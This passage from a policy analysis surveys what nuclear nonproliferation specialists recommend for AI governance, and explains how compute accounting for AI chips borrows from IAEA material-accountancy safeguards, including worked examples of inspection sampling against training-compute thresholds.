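Hatz's bibliography contains at least one clear case of an author with nuclear training. Edward Geist, a historian of nuclear civil defence, published an article in 2016 arguing that it was too late to stop an AI arms race and that governments must manage it. Hatz cites him among the authors who turn to norms, transparency, confidence-building and expert communities where formal verification is too difficult. Geist is only one author, but he asked for less than Altman did.

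## What have nuclear specialists recommended for AI?

OpenAI called for an agency like the IAEA in May 2023, and within six weeks nuclear specialists had published at least two detailed objections. People with nuclear careers have since recommended regulation like that for drugs, domestic law, a standing forum with AI companies and tighter export controls. Few have asked for a new treaty or inspectorate for frontier AI, though one would expect many to if nuclear training led people to favor treaties.

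### Objections to an IAEA for AI

Ian Stewart works on nonproliferation at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), he accepted that the comparison looks reasonable at first, but thought the IAEA a poor model for governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Governments had built up nuclear safeguards in response to urgent threats. Stewart thought they would need a similar consensus about AI before they acted together, and in 2023 nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also argued that private companies dominate AI, that AI is intangible and so hard to safeguard in the way nuclear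 material is, and that researchers should identify specific paths to catastrophe before anyone designs controls.

Some paths to serious harm have become clearer since then. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) give two examples. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Several developers also added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. These are the kind of specific dangers Stewart wanted people to identify, although they involve human misuse rather than an AI system acting on its own.

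Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist, ran a verification institute and the UN's disarmament research institute before joining Chatham House, the London foreign policy think tank. She wrote *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) with Yasmin Afina, a researcher on security and technology. They praised the IAEA's record but argued that its methods would not transfer to AI. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have measurable signatures, and inspectors who find a tiny trace can expose secret work. AI is mostly software, and companies design it for mass use. They mention only in passing that training can require supercomputers, and do not consider whether inspectors could count the chips instead.

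Afina and Lewis also complained that fear of catastrophe was distracting from harm already under way, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Their complaint resembles the charge of neglect, but a nuclear specialist was among those making it, and its targets included industry leaders who had compared AI to nuclear war. They added that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, a judgement that would be harder to defend after the events of 2026.

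As an alternative model, Afina and Lewis suggested the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Under a similar system, an AI developer would launch a product in stages, submit to audits, and assess the product's direct and indirect effects. They also recommended studying the EU's reference laboratory for genetically modified food, and how different countries regulate gene editing and embryo research.

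At the international level, they preferred a body like the UN's climate panel, which gathers evidence for governments but does not carry out inspections. It could be a new agency or an extension of an existing one, such as the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise the rules on radio. Either would be much weaker than the agency OpenAI had proposed.

A drug regulator has most of its power when a company wants to sell something. An AI regulator designed the same way would have little power over a developer that kept a model in-house and used it to speed up its own research. This gap was less obvious in 2023. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing were worried about this use of AI.

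### How the nuclear line was drawn

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who wrote a history of the IAEA, thinks nuclear technology has no hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. People who reject the nuclear analogy often say that it does, and that AI doesn't. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes most proliferation crises as disputes about where the line was. Iran's enrichment programme is a familiar example, since the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers negotiated the thresholds, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when these were not the most foolproof.

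Panda objects that the IAEA has a firm idea, based on physics, of how much material matters. Röhrlich's point answers only part of this objection. Physics does not determine which activities a country without nuclear weapons may pursue, or how closely inspectors may watch them. Governments negotiated those rules for nuclear energy, and they could negotiate similar ones for AI.

Röhrlich also questions whether the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI does now, and several of them doubted that anyone could stop the weapons from spreading. If she is right, the consensus that Stewart wanted governments to reach first was less complete in the nuclear case than he implied. But she notes that building the first international nuclear authority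 took more than a decade after the war, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy it for AI. She does not propose an institution of her own.

### Governing AI at home first

By 2026 nuclear specialists were objecting to the nuclear analogy as a whole, as well as to the idea of an "IAEA for AI". LaRoche and Panda made the broader objection in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Gibbons quotes their point that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". AI companies release new models every few weeks under the laws of the countries where they operate.

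LaRoche and Panda conclude that governing AI at home should come before international frameworks, and they think the same was true of nuclear weapons. American history partly supports them. In August 1946 Congress placed atomic energy under a civilian commission, while the Baruch Plan was making little progress at the UN. But the same law cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, so domestic rules can also make international arrangements harder.

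Their order of work depends on whether a country can restrain its own developers without losing too much ground to others. Amodei and the employees who signed the pacing letter want international coordination because they doubt this. But a government that does not know what its own companies are doing has little to offer a rival in a negotiation, so domestic reporting and testing would be useful even to people who want a treaty. Panda does not reject international work. In their essay on verification, Panda and McKeon call verification one of the areas where the "otherwise troubled" nuclear analogy offers useful guidance.

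Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who has written a book on American leadership of the nonproliferation regime, examines three parts of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI that she thinks others have analysed too little: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project as a model for AI. On command and control, she compares the heads of AI companies with American presidents, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, a power called sole authority. Gibbons writes that although Altman and Amodei are not launching weapons, each can release a model that malicious users might later turn against large numbers of people.

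She finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and several other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision. The comparison is loose, because the harm from a model depends on what other people do with it, and governments can sometimes intervene after a release, as the US government did in June 2026. Still, her concern is who makes decisions inside a private company, and a treaty between governments might not address that at all.

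The Manhattan Project comparison has come largely from officials. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a similar programme to race to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and she wants to give the US government space and time to address the threats from advanced AI.

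Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable disliked Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project. They suggested that the US government rely on existing corporate law and on tort law, under which injured people can sue those who harmed them. They wanted AI companies to set their own red lines against the use of their systems in authorizing nuclear launches. They also thought international engagement was necessary, though they had doubts about copying the nonproliferation regime.

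These views came partly from outside the nuclear field. The 60 or more people at the roundtable included AI specialists, and the Future of Life Institute, best known for its campaigns on AI risk, co-hosted and funded the event. The institute wanted to hear what nuclear specialists thought, and the suggestions it heard included using ordinary domestic law.

### Working with AI companies

Other specialists are keener to see nuclear expertise used, and Andrew Jones comes closer than the writers above to what the critics have in mind. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, he argues that nuclear policy experts know how to manage escalation, build norms between competitors and design institutions. He wants them to take part in UN discussions of AI and in diplomacy over its military uses. He also sees a parallel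 for AI export controls in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that promotes common practice on nuclear exports.

Jones acknowledges the usual objections to copying nuclear governance. He also wants nuclear experts to work with companies on their responsible scaling policies, in which developers voluntarily set out how they will guard against catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Nuclear specialists would explain the nuclear risks to technical staff, help refine the policies, and try to develop standards that everyone could accept. Company employees would attend policy workshops and informal diplomatic meetings.

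Nuclear specialists are partly promoting their own services here. Jones credits nuclear governance with preventing any use of nuclear weapons since 1945, but its effect is hard to separate from those of deterrence and luck. A nuclear expert's technical knowledge would also cover only some of the risks in a scaling policy. Jones's proposal for company policies is still sensible, and it contradicts the idea that nuclear specialists have no interest in private developers.

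The James Martin Center put much of this into practice on 8 and 9 April 2026, when it brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. They came from universities, think tanks, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry. Asilomar has long been associated with efforts to govern new technologies, most famously a 1975 meeting where biologists discussed the hazards of genetic engineering.

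After the meeting, Herzog and colleagues called for a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They argue that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, but that experts on weapons and conflict have to judge when a capability creates a real security risk. They say the industry has often stopped short of restricting its commercially valuable models. Developers would still have a conflict of interest when helping to set limits on their own products, so the forum would probably need government backing to settle disagreements.

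The organisers, acting as the conference secretariat, also adopted seven principles based on the discussions, so the principles do not commit everyone who attended. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, assign duties to companies as well as states. Developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to acquire or use, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Berke and her colleagues call AI companies "geopolitical actors" and want their legal, financial and institutional obligations to reflect the priority of preventing extinction.

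Other principles are closer to traditional arms control. International cooperation should align with the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. Restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities should be paired with efforts to reduce demand for them among states and others. The organisers also favour confidence-building measures and "behavioural arms control", which restricts what states do rather than how many weapons they own. The programme is mixed and covers only part of AI governance.

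In July, three of the organisers gave the effort a more traditional name, anticipatory arms control. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe frontier AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Arms Control Today, which published the article, summarises their position as a call for governments, AI companies, security experts and others concerned with human survival to shape the technology together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies presents the article as an explanation of why the Asilomar process is necessary, so both names refer to the same initiative. The article gives companies a role that readers would probably not expect from its title, which suggests treaties between states.

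Close study of the IAEA can also lead to proposals that require no treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Christina Krawec (2026) assesses 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. Of the three she discusses at length, she rates a public database of open information about AI as the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or developer. She ranks voluntary reporting by companies second and compulsory lists of data-centre hardware last, since the lists would require a central body with legal powers. Her detailed description of the daily work of IAEA analysts suggests that she knows the agency well. However, the affiliations on her paper, a company and an AI fellowship, do not show whether she had a nuclear career.

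### Opposition to AI arms control

The nuclear field also includes people who distrust arms control in general. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue that an agreement with China would restrain only the United States. Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

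Dodge and Hochberg give two reasons why Beijing might want such an agreement. American law would force American companies to comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China also lags in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare the cheating they expect from China with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and with the Soviet record on arms control. They add that treaties limited what Americans could learn about the restricted weapons, while a rival that cheated went on learning.

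They also consider verification impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Their nuclear precedent is Atoms for Peace, which they say spread technology and trained personnel that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea chips, cloud access, software, intellectual property and talent, and they want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible.

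Their case has weak points. They say that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power, yet they want to control chips already in circulation, which would require officials to know where those chips are. They also pay little attention to arrangements that did reveal what a rival was doing, such as the stationing of inspectors at the Russian missile factory, although Washington later found Russia in breach of the treaty that put them there. An agreement that China would keep only when it served Chinese interests may still be worth having if it also serves American interests.

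Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the middle section of their article, using ideas and a structure that came from one author's conversation with it. That section includes their argument that AI does not suit the counting methods of arms control. Whatever its merits, the argument is therefore poor evidence of what a nuclear career leads people to think.

As the charge suggests, Dodge and Hochberg see AI mainly as a contest between states and say little about making private developers safer. But contrary to the charge, they oppose treaties and rely mainly on export controls, which are a matter of domestic law.

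### AI inside nuclear command systems

Much of what the nuclear field publishes on AI is about a different subject, the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and give orders to their nuclear forces. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as evidence of a growing international consensus. Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau during the first Trump administration, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that when most people hear about AI and nuclear weapons, they first think that leaders might leave such a decision to a machine.

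Many specialists worry more about subtler dangers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to AI, partly because it can be deliberately deceived and has little relevant data to learn from. It warns that AI could instead make humans more likely to go to war through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that existing systems could worsen leaders' blind spots in a crisis, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

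Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable identified eight possible uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise, including weapons research, maintenance, early warning, planning and advice to the president. They considered research among the less risky uses and thought the risk from decision support could be extreme. One panelist pointed out that delay can be valuable in a crisis because slow human diplomacy gives both sides time to step back. In its report, the Federation also warns that AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons, which might tempt their owner to use them before losing them. Three of the report's five policy options deal specifically with AI in nuclear systems. These are limits on its role in launch functions, special testing, and a preference for lower-risk uses such as maintenance.

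Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, returned to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* recalls the Baruch Plan in urging governments to negotiate such rules. In 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, met in connection with an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV and produced the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* cautions that the declaration's importance depends on whether governments, international organisations and technology companies turn its principles into practical safeguards.

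Agreements between governments make obvious sense for AI in nuclear command, because governments own the weapons and the command systems. Counting all this work as AI governance would make nuclear specialists look far more devoted to state-centric governance than they are when they write about frontier AI. The subjects overlap, since the military may buy decision-support tools from the companies that sell chatbots. But a promise to keep humans in charge of a launch doesn't limit how a company trains or releases a model.

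A separate concern is that AI could help someone build a bomb or use a nuclear plant as a weapon. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) considers a modern nuclear weapon probably too difficult for a group to build without a state behind it. It recommends concentrating on protecting fissile material and the sites that hold it. Nuclear specialists have the most experience with this kind of security, and people can discuss it without revealing how a weapon works.

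### The recommendations compared

The table leaves out the work on command systems and sorts the other positions by what they would have people do.

| Source | Main recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart | Work out how AI could cause a catastrophe before designing controls | Researchers, then governments |
| Afina and Lewis | Drug-style regulation, with an international body to gather evidence or set standards | Regulators, companies and international agencies |
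| LaRoche and Panda | Domestic governance before international frameworks | National governments |
| Gibbons | Space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI | The US government |
| Federation of American Scientists | Existing corporate and tort law, company red lines and gradual norm-building | Courts, companies and governments |
| Jones | Nuclear expertise in diplomacy and in company safety policies | Governments, companies and nuclear experts |
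| Herzog and colleagues | A standing forum on dangerous capabilities | AI developers and security experts |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Denial of chips, software and talent to rivals | The United States and its allies |

None of these eight specialists recommends an IAEA for AI or a treaty to limit frontier models, though Jones comes closest. Their positions range from skepticism about catastrophic risk to support for an all-out technological race, so nuclear training does not seem to lead reliably to one view of how to govern AI. When they share a concern, it is often about the role of private companies.

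Published essays are not a representative sample of the profession, however. The early writers were responding to a famous proposal from an AI company, and specialists who thought it reasonable had less reason to write. Almost all the essays appeared in English, for American or European readers. Serving inspectors and treaty negotiators might have different views but are often not free to publish them.

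There are also fewer independent voices than publications. Panda wrote a background paper for the Federation's roundtable as well as his essays with LaRoche and McKeon. Stewart and the Asilomar organisers belong to the same research centre. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published a nearly identical version of Dodge and Hochberg's article in a separate series. Asking arms control professionals and AI researchers the same survey questions would give much better evidence of how nuclear training affects people's preferences.

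## How does compute accounting work, and what did it take from nuclear verification?

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, and several AI proposals closely copy this system. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. But no nuclear method reveals what a chip has computed, so the designers of AI verification borrowed methods from computer security to check this. Most of those designers came from AI research or AI policy and learned about nuclear safeguards by reading.

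### How inspectors account for nuclear material

A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement tells the IAEA where it keeps nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility. The IAEA then works out how someone might remove material from the facility. It divides the facility into "material balance areas" and chooses key points for measuring the material the operator holds or moves.

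The operator keeps accounts for each area and periodically takes stock. Krawec describes the result, a physical inventory listing, as an itemised record of the type, quantity, location and form of all the material, with any changes since the last report. Analysts then check whether the books balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

When nuclear material is in sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count the assemblies and see whether any are missing. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because they have to be measured, and every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and could measure it to within 0.1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms.

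The IAEA estimates that a country needs eight kilograms of plutonium to make one nuclear weapon, and calls this amount a "significant quantity." Baker lists the other significant quantities as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Critics think a weapon could take as little as an eighth of these amounts. The agency also sets deadlines for detection, based on how long a country would need to turn each material into a bomb. The deadline is one month for fresh material directly usable in a weapon, three months if the material has been in a reactor, and a year if it needs further processing such as enrichment. These deadlines largely determine how often inspectors visit.

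Inspectors weigh containers, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency accepts a detection probability of 90–95%, because raising it further would take many more measurements.

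Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat measurements. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening it, the last measurement still holds. Nuclear Engineering International calls accountancy the basic measure and seals and cameras important complements to it. According to the IAEA (2015), countries sent the agency almost a million accounting entries in 2014. That year, its inspectors made more than 2,700 inspections and design checks and applied more than 23,000 seals.

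These checks compare a country's declaration with what inspectors find at the declared sites, so they cannot reveal a plant the country never declared. As far as Baker could establish, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Yet by one count, seven countries without nuclear weapons pursued them while belonging to the NPT. Iraq ran part of its secret programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

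Inspectors use different methods to find secret sites. They study satellite images and wipe surfaces to collect stray particles of nuclear material. They rely most on tips from national intelligence agencies, which Baker thinks the IAEA cannot replace.

The agency's published conclusions reflect this limit. In the early 2020s, according to Hiroshima for Peace, it concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 60 countries whose assessments were unfinished, and 45 more that had not brought the Additional Protocol into force, it could vouch only for the declared material. The conclusion for the United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states covers only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

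### The same steps for chips

Three works describe most of the parts of an accounting system for chips: Baker's report, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. Chinchilla is a language model from Google DeepMind.

A register of chips, starting at the factory, would serve the same purpose as a country's declaration in nuclear verification. Sastry and colleagues suggest that makers, sellers and resellers could record every transfer of an advanced AI chip in a ledger that auditors can check. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to forge. One early idea is to use tiny physical differences between chips as fingerprints, but it is not yet clear how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip.

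Shavit notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with the precision that efficient AI training requires. Inspectors could therefore count each plant's output. Other companies then cut and package the chips, so each transfer between firms has to be recorded. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.

Baker adds several checks at the factory. Instruments on the machines could record production, auditors could look for undeclared purchases of raw materials, and monitors could watch the gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile plants. The register also has to record when chips are taken out of use. An owner could claim to have melted down a batch of old chips and secretly keep using them, so Baker wants inspectors to verify that the chips are destroyed.

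To check locations, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. An owner might say that a missing chip had just left for another site. To address this, Baker proposes a rule that the IAEA applies to some nuclear material. Under that rule, the operator declares each delivery and holds it for a set time, so that inspectors can arrive unexpectedly and find it there. Owners who do not want foreign inspectors inside a data centre could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

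Inspectors also need usage records, because a chip can be in the right place and still be used for something forbidden. The simplest records come from cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already count chip-hours to bill customers. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring these companies to identify their customers and report large jobs. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government before the largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

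Two rival governments would hardly trust each other's invoices. Shavit therefore designed a record that a suspicious outsider could test:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the AI model that it holds in memory. The software stores a "hash" of the copy, a short code that matches only that copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
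3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the stored codes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each code, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the training to test whether the transcript is genuine, and then checks whether the run broke any rule.

The random timing matters because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy. The trusted cluster lets the developer prove compliance without handing over the model or its data.

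Shavit offers this as an outline with unsolved problems. For example, the same chips also run climate simulations and other scientific work, and no simple test distinguishes that work from AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt at first, so inspectors could vouch only for the chips that owners let them monitor.

The last element is a threshold, which corresponds to the significant quantity. It is usually a number of arithmetic operations, and a training run that exceeds it triggers a duty or a ban. Sastry and colleagues consider total compute a good rough guide to the risk from the most capable general-purpose models, but a poor one for some specialised systems. They want regulators to review any threshold at least once a year, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations.

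### A worked example

Suppose a country's register lists 100,000 chips, and an owner secretly moves 1,000 of them to a hidden site. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the figure Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100. Chips seldom reach full speed during training, so assume that they average 40% of it for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

Inspectors now pick 300 serial numbers at random. Since 99% of the registered chips are where they should be, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A missing chip would start an inquiry but not settle it, since the cause could be a clerical error. The IAEA treats anomalies the same way. It first asks the country for an explanation and may repeat the count.

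Baker gives a general formula for the number of checks, *n*:

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *p* is the desired probability of detection, *M* the number of missing chips and *N* the number on the register. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that is missing. If the same 1,000 chips disappeared from a register of 10 million, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for the same 95% chance of detection.

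The hidden run of 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below the thresholds in two existing laws but above the limit in a draft treaty. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the hidden run would reach 3% of that level. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, about three times the size of the hidden run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft superintelligence treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the size of the hidden run.

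For each threshold, the table shows how many chips an owner would have to divert to reach it in 90 days, and how many checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding one missing. The assumptions are the same for every threshold.

| Threshold | Chips diverted, out of 100,000 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (draft treaty) | about 320 | about 930 |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU AI Act) | about 3,200 | about 90 |
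| 10²⁶ operations (California's SB 53) | about 32,000 | about 8 |

A stricter limit is therefore harder to verify, because a violation takes fewer chips and less time. The 1,000 diverted chips would pass the treaty's limit in 29 days but need more than nine months to reach the European threshold. The treaty's inspectors would have to visit about as often as the IAEA does for its most sensitive material. Faster chips make both problems worse. If each chip performed three times as many operations per second, a third as many chips could pass the limit in the same time.

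Counting chips would not catch an owner who left them all in place and used them for a forbidden run. To detect that, inspectors need something like Shavit's logs. His formula also includes the chance that a chip in the run has stored a recent copy of the model. If each chip stores a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run will have stored one within a month. The inspectors in the example would then need about 315 checks instead of 300, assuming the rest of the system works.

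Shavit's scheme is designed to detect only training runs that use at least twice the legal compute limit. A copy of the model's weights from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training before exceeding the limit. Inspectors can allow for this by setting their detection threshold at half the legal limit.

Shavit estimates that larger training runs can be caught with far fewer checks. For an owner with 100,000 chips, he calculates how many checks would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would require about 24,300 checks a year. A run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations would require about 60.

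Several owners could also cheat together by each contributing a few chips, so inspectors might have to treat all the world's chips as one pool. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Baker also concludes that inspection costs could be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards, though he calls his figures back-of-the-envelope.

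These calculations don't cover unregistered chips. If a developer had another 1,000 smuggled chips, inspectors could find all 100,000 registered chips in place and still miss a run of 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Iraq's secret programme exposed the same weakness in nuclear accounting. The problem would exist from the first day, since companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023. Many of those chips lack the security features that Shavit's system needs, and governments may be unable to find them.

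### What the designers borrowed

Baker took the most from nuclear verification. The declarations, random inspections, cameras and monitored gates he proposes all have direct precedents in safeguards or arms control. He relies on Shavit for the mechanisms inside the chip, and his formula for the number of checks is a simplified version of Shavit's.

He was at Stanford and did most of the work on the report as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. His main sources on nuclear verification were a textbook and the treaties themselves. He thanks John Carlson, who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, and Warren Stern, a former head of the US government's nuclear detection office, for generous feedback.

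Baker's most distinctive lesson from nuclear history, which a specialist in chip security would be unlikely to think of, is that inspection systems can start small and grow. The first IAEA safeguards covered little more than research reactors. They expanded to all declared facilities and, in the 1990s, to the search for undeclared ones. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer than those the agency could adopt by majority vote. Baker therefore recommends starting early with an incomplete system for AI that has enough legal flexibility to expand after a scare.

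Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, uses the IAEA mainly as evidence that such a system is possible. He points out that governments found a way to check whether centrifuges were making reactor fuel or bomb material. The technical parts of his design come from elsewhere. The transcripts build on "proof-of-learning", a 2021 method for showing that someone carried out a training run. He cites Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining and Apple's rule that iPhones run only approved programs as precedents for controlling chips through their built-in software. He describes the register of owners as an extension of the tracking that already supports American export controls.

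Shavit's first use for the system is to let a government check companies on its own territory, and the second is to support agreements between countries. Sastry and colleagues write for national regulators and companies as well as coalitions of states. Much of compute accounting would work without a treaty, which counts against the idea that nuclear precedents lead only to agreements between governments.

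The paper by Sastry and colleagues has 19 authors, five of them from OpenAI and most of the others from universities and AI governance institutes. None is known mainly for a nuclear career. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it, and because few companies produce the chips. Their proposed chip register draws on research into export controls, and their proposed rules for cloud companies draw on the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. They discuss uranium mostly in an appendix.

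These three works came from a small circle of people. Shavit thanks Baker for feedback, Baker credits Shavit with informing his thinking about hardware, and both commented on the paper by Sastry and colleagues. All three papers thank Jade Leung, whom OpenAI's leaders also thanked in their 2023 post, and Baker credits her with guiding his choice of research questions. Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, published "Chips for Peace" the same year as their paper. The idea of treating chips like nuclear material seems to have spread among AI governance researchers who knew one another, with nuclear specialists occasionally advising them.

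Krawec instead starts with the IAEA's tools and looks for possible AI equivalents. She groups the tools by where the information comes from: countries' own reports, the agency's inspections, and everything else, such as news and trade records. She thinks the agency's strength is that it compares these sources with one another.

Her equivalent of the physical inventory listing is a confidential report of a data-centre operator's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. She considers a public database more feasible. It would be modelled on one in which the IAEA collects open information. The agency's software searches news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. A version for AI could include hardware shipping records, and so might help researchers notice undeclared chips or data centres, which accounting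 cannot reveal.

In July 2025 Baker published a more developed design with four co-authors, two of whom, Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage, had also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues. The new design has six layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and reports from people such as whistleblowers. The devices and chip features come from computer security. Relying on several overlapping layers is an old principle of nuclear verification, which Baker had emphasised in 2023 because any single method can fail. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and the rest need much more testing.

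Defenders of nuclear-trained experts are therefore right that compute accounting draws heavily on nuclear practice. But its main designers had read about safeguards and, at least in Baker's case, consulted people who had worked on them, so this influence doesn't show that nuclear careers produced the idea.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Hatz compares chip controls to controls on fissile material, and Sastry and colleagues draw a similar parallel. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model, much as mills turn ore into concentrate, which plants then enrich. But Sastry and colleagues admit that the match is inexact, because a chip does the processing rather than being the material processed. On this view, a chip resembles a centrifuge, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant.

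Enriched uranium still exists after the centrifuges stop, so inspectors can weigh it and check the amount against the records. A training run leaves no comparable material to measure, because the chips are unchanged and the only product is a file that the owner can copy or hide. Inspectors therefore need usage records to establish what a developer did with its chips, since a register of chips shows only the computing capacity it had.

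The closest nuclear precedent for a chip register may be the 2015 agreement with Iran, under which inspectors monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spares. Iran also had to get approval for many nuclear-related purchases abroad. According to Baker, the parties complied for years before the agreement broke down. Those years of compliance are an encouraging example of tracking equipment, although they involved one country under heavy pressure.

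Chips also give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders. Baker finds no obvious equivalent of the stray particles that can expose secret enrichment. Satellites can spot large data centres, but Sastry and colleagues note that most of these contain ordinary computers and that a determined government could build underground. Inspectors looking for undeclared AI sites would therefore lack some of the IAEA's best tools.

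Sastry and colleagues concede other differences. A hidden stock of enriched uranium is strong evidence of a weapons programme, but a secret training run is weaker evidence of its owner's intentions because a capable model has many uses. Someone who obtains a weapon design still needs the nuclear material, whereas someone who obtains a finished model can skip the expensive training.

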